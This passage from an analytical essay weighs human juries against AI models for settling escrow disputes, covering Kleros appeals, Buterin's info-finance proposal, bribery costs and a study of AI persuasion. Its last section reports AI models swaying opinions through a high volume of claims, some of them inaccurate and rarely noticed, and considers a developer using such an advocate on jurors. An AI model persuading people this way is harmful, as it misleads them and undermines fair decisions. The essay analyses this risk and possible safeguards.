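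A juror who disagrees with the rest of the panel also has some reason to vote honestly. A specification for the second version of Kleros, hosted by the engineering company Nethermind, calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect. If an appeal vindicates one juror against all the others, that juror receives the whole round's fees and lost deposits. Schuh's system has a similar rule, and both rules help only if someone appeals. In his example, a lone dissenter on a jury of three would gain 415 dollars if the final ruling agreed with him and lose 200 if it did not, so dissent pays if he expects at least a one-in-three chance of vindication.

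Kleros claims that appeals ensure its final decisions "always converge to the truth", but it gives no measured error rate. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that no one had studied that rate empirically, so the claim was still conjecture. Hochgürtel and Eidenmueller object that jurors may instead converge on a shared prejudice. Kleros reports more than a thousand cases and over 760 active jurors, which is a useful record of a working system. But GenLayer claims at least 20,000 AI decisions a day, far more than a jury service of that size could review.

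### AI proposals that people settle

AI models could instead propose an answer to every dispute, with people deciding only the few that someone contests. Suppose it costs one dollar in total for five models to examine each website, and 60 dollars for a human jury to decide a case. If 5% of 1,000 disputes go to a jury, the total cost is 4,000 dollars, compared with 60,000 for a jury in every case.

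Buterin's info finance proposal is a market-based version of this in which anyone could enter a model. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*, anyone could also trigger a spot check by the human jury. In the website escrow, the models might bet on whether a jury would approve the site. A model that detected the broken checkout could profit by betting against one that missed it. If nobody requested a jury before payment, the contract would follow the market's prediction.

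Small disputes would normally attract too few traders. Coinlive's *From prediction markets to info finance*, a repost of Buterin's 2024 essay, argues that AI changes this because models are cheap enough to run on questions with as little as 10 dollars of trading. Any subsidy needed to attract them would also be small. This is plausible, but a cheap model may not find a defect that someone has spent weeks hiding.

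Random checks alone would do little for an individual client. If a jury reviewed 5% of cases before payment and corrected every error, the success rate of the developer's attack would fall only from 30% to 28.5%, and he would still expect to gain about 22,000 dollars. Random checks are better for finding out which models deserve trust. The client also needs the right to call a jury in his own case and enough time to do so.

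The market also repeats the jury's mistakes. If jurors tend to approve attractive websites without testing the checkout, the most profitable model is one that predicts that habit. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposted the news, quotes Buterin as saying that the trusted source should realistically be a human jury "aided by all the LLMs" (large language models). LLMs could save jurors time, but if jurors consult the same models that the developer has already misled, the appeal may add little independent judgment.

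### Bribes, costs and delay

Human jurors bring back the problem of bribery. In Schuh's example, each juror earns a five-dollar fee and can lose 200 dollars for voting against the final ruling. The developer could bribe two of three jurors for about 205 dollars each, or 410 dollars in total, and win the 2,000-dollar escrow. If the client appealed every time, the developer would have to bribe 30 jurors across four panels, which would cost at least 6,150 dollars. For the same protection on a 100,000-dollar escrow, each juror would have to risk more than 3,300 dollars, which means staking about 16,600 dollars under the example's 20% penalty.

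The calculation assumes that the client keeps appealing. Schuh acknowledges that the developer could pay him to stop. In an escrow, this resembles an ordinary settlement, and the client at least receives some money. But in a DAO, the person willing to appeal could accept a private payment while the other members bore the loss.

Secrecy makes jurors harder to bribe. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), a proposal for tokens with reversible transfers, describes a way to select judges so that none can prove he was chosen until all have voted. According to the proposal, this would make bribery harder but not impossible. Accord hides the votes until the reveal stage, but a juror can still prove to a briber how he voted by sharing the secret data behind his vote.

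Jurors also need to be paid enough to do the work properly. A juror who earns a flat fee has no financial reason to read the evidence, and *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* observes that the juror's best strategy is to flip a coin. Penalties for disagreeing with the majority discourage this, but five dollars is too little to pay for a careful test of an online shop. Even at that rate, Schuh's example costs 15 dollars in jurors' fees and takes about four days, while a model can rule within minutes for perhaps 20 cents.

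### Whether AI can persuade the jurors

A developer who cannot bribe the jury may still be able to persuade it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses.

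The apparent reason was volume, since the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the models down and limited them to messages of similar length, the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had lied.

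Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. As a rough illustration, suppose three jurors at first reject the website and change their minds independently at these rates. The developer would win a majority 47% of the time with an AI advocate and 15% to 27% of the time with a human one. An appeal to 31 jurors would reduce the developer's chance with an AI advocate only to about 41%.

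Real disputes may be quite different. Hackenburg and colleagues studied policy opinions among paid survey participants, not jurors who could inspect evidence or lose money for a bad vote. Nobody in the study argued the other side in the same conversation, whereas the client in a dispute can reply, perhaps with an AI of his own. The AI models' average effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey five to ten months later, but that decline would help the client little because jurors vote within days.

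An operator could give both parties the same short word limit and forbid private conversations with jurors. The experiment supports limiting volume, but it changed message length and speed together, so it does not show how much a word limit alone would help. A limit could also leave too little room for an honest explanation of a complicated fault. For the checkout, at least, the operator could require jurors to try to make a purchase before they read either side's argument.
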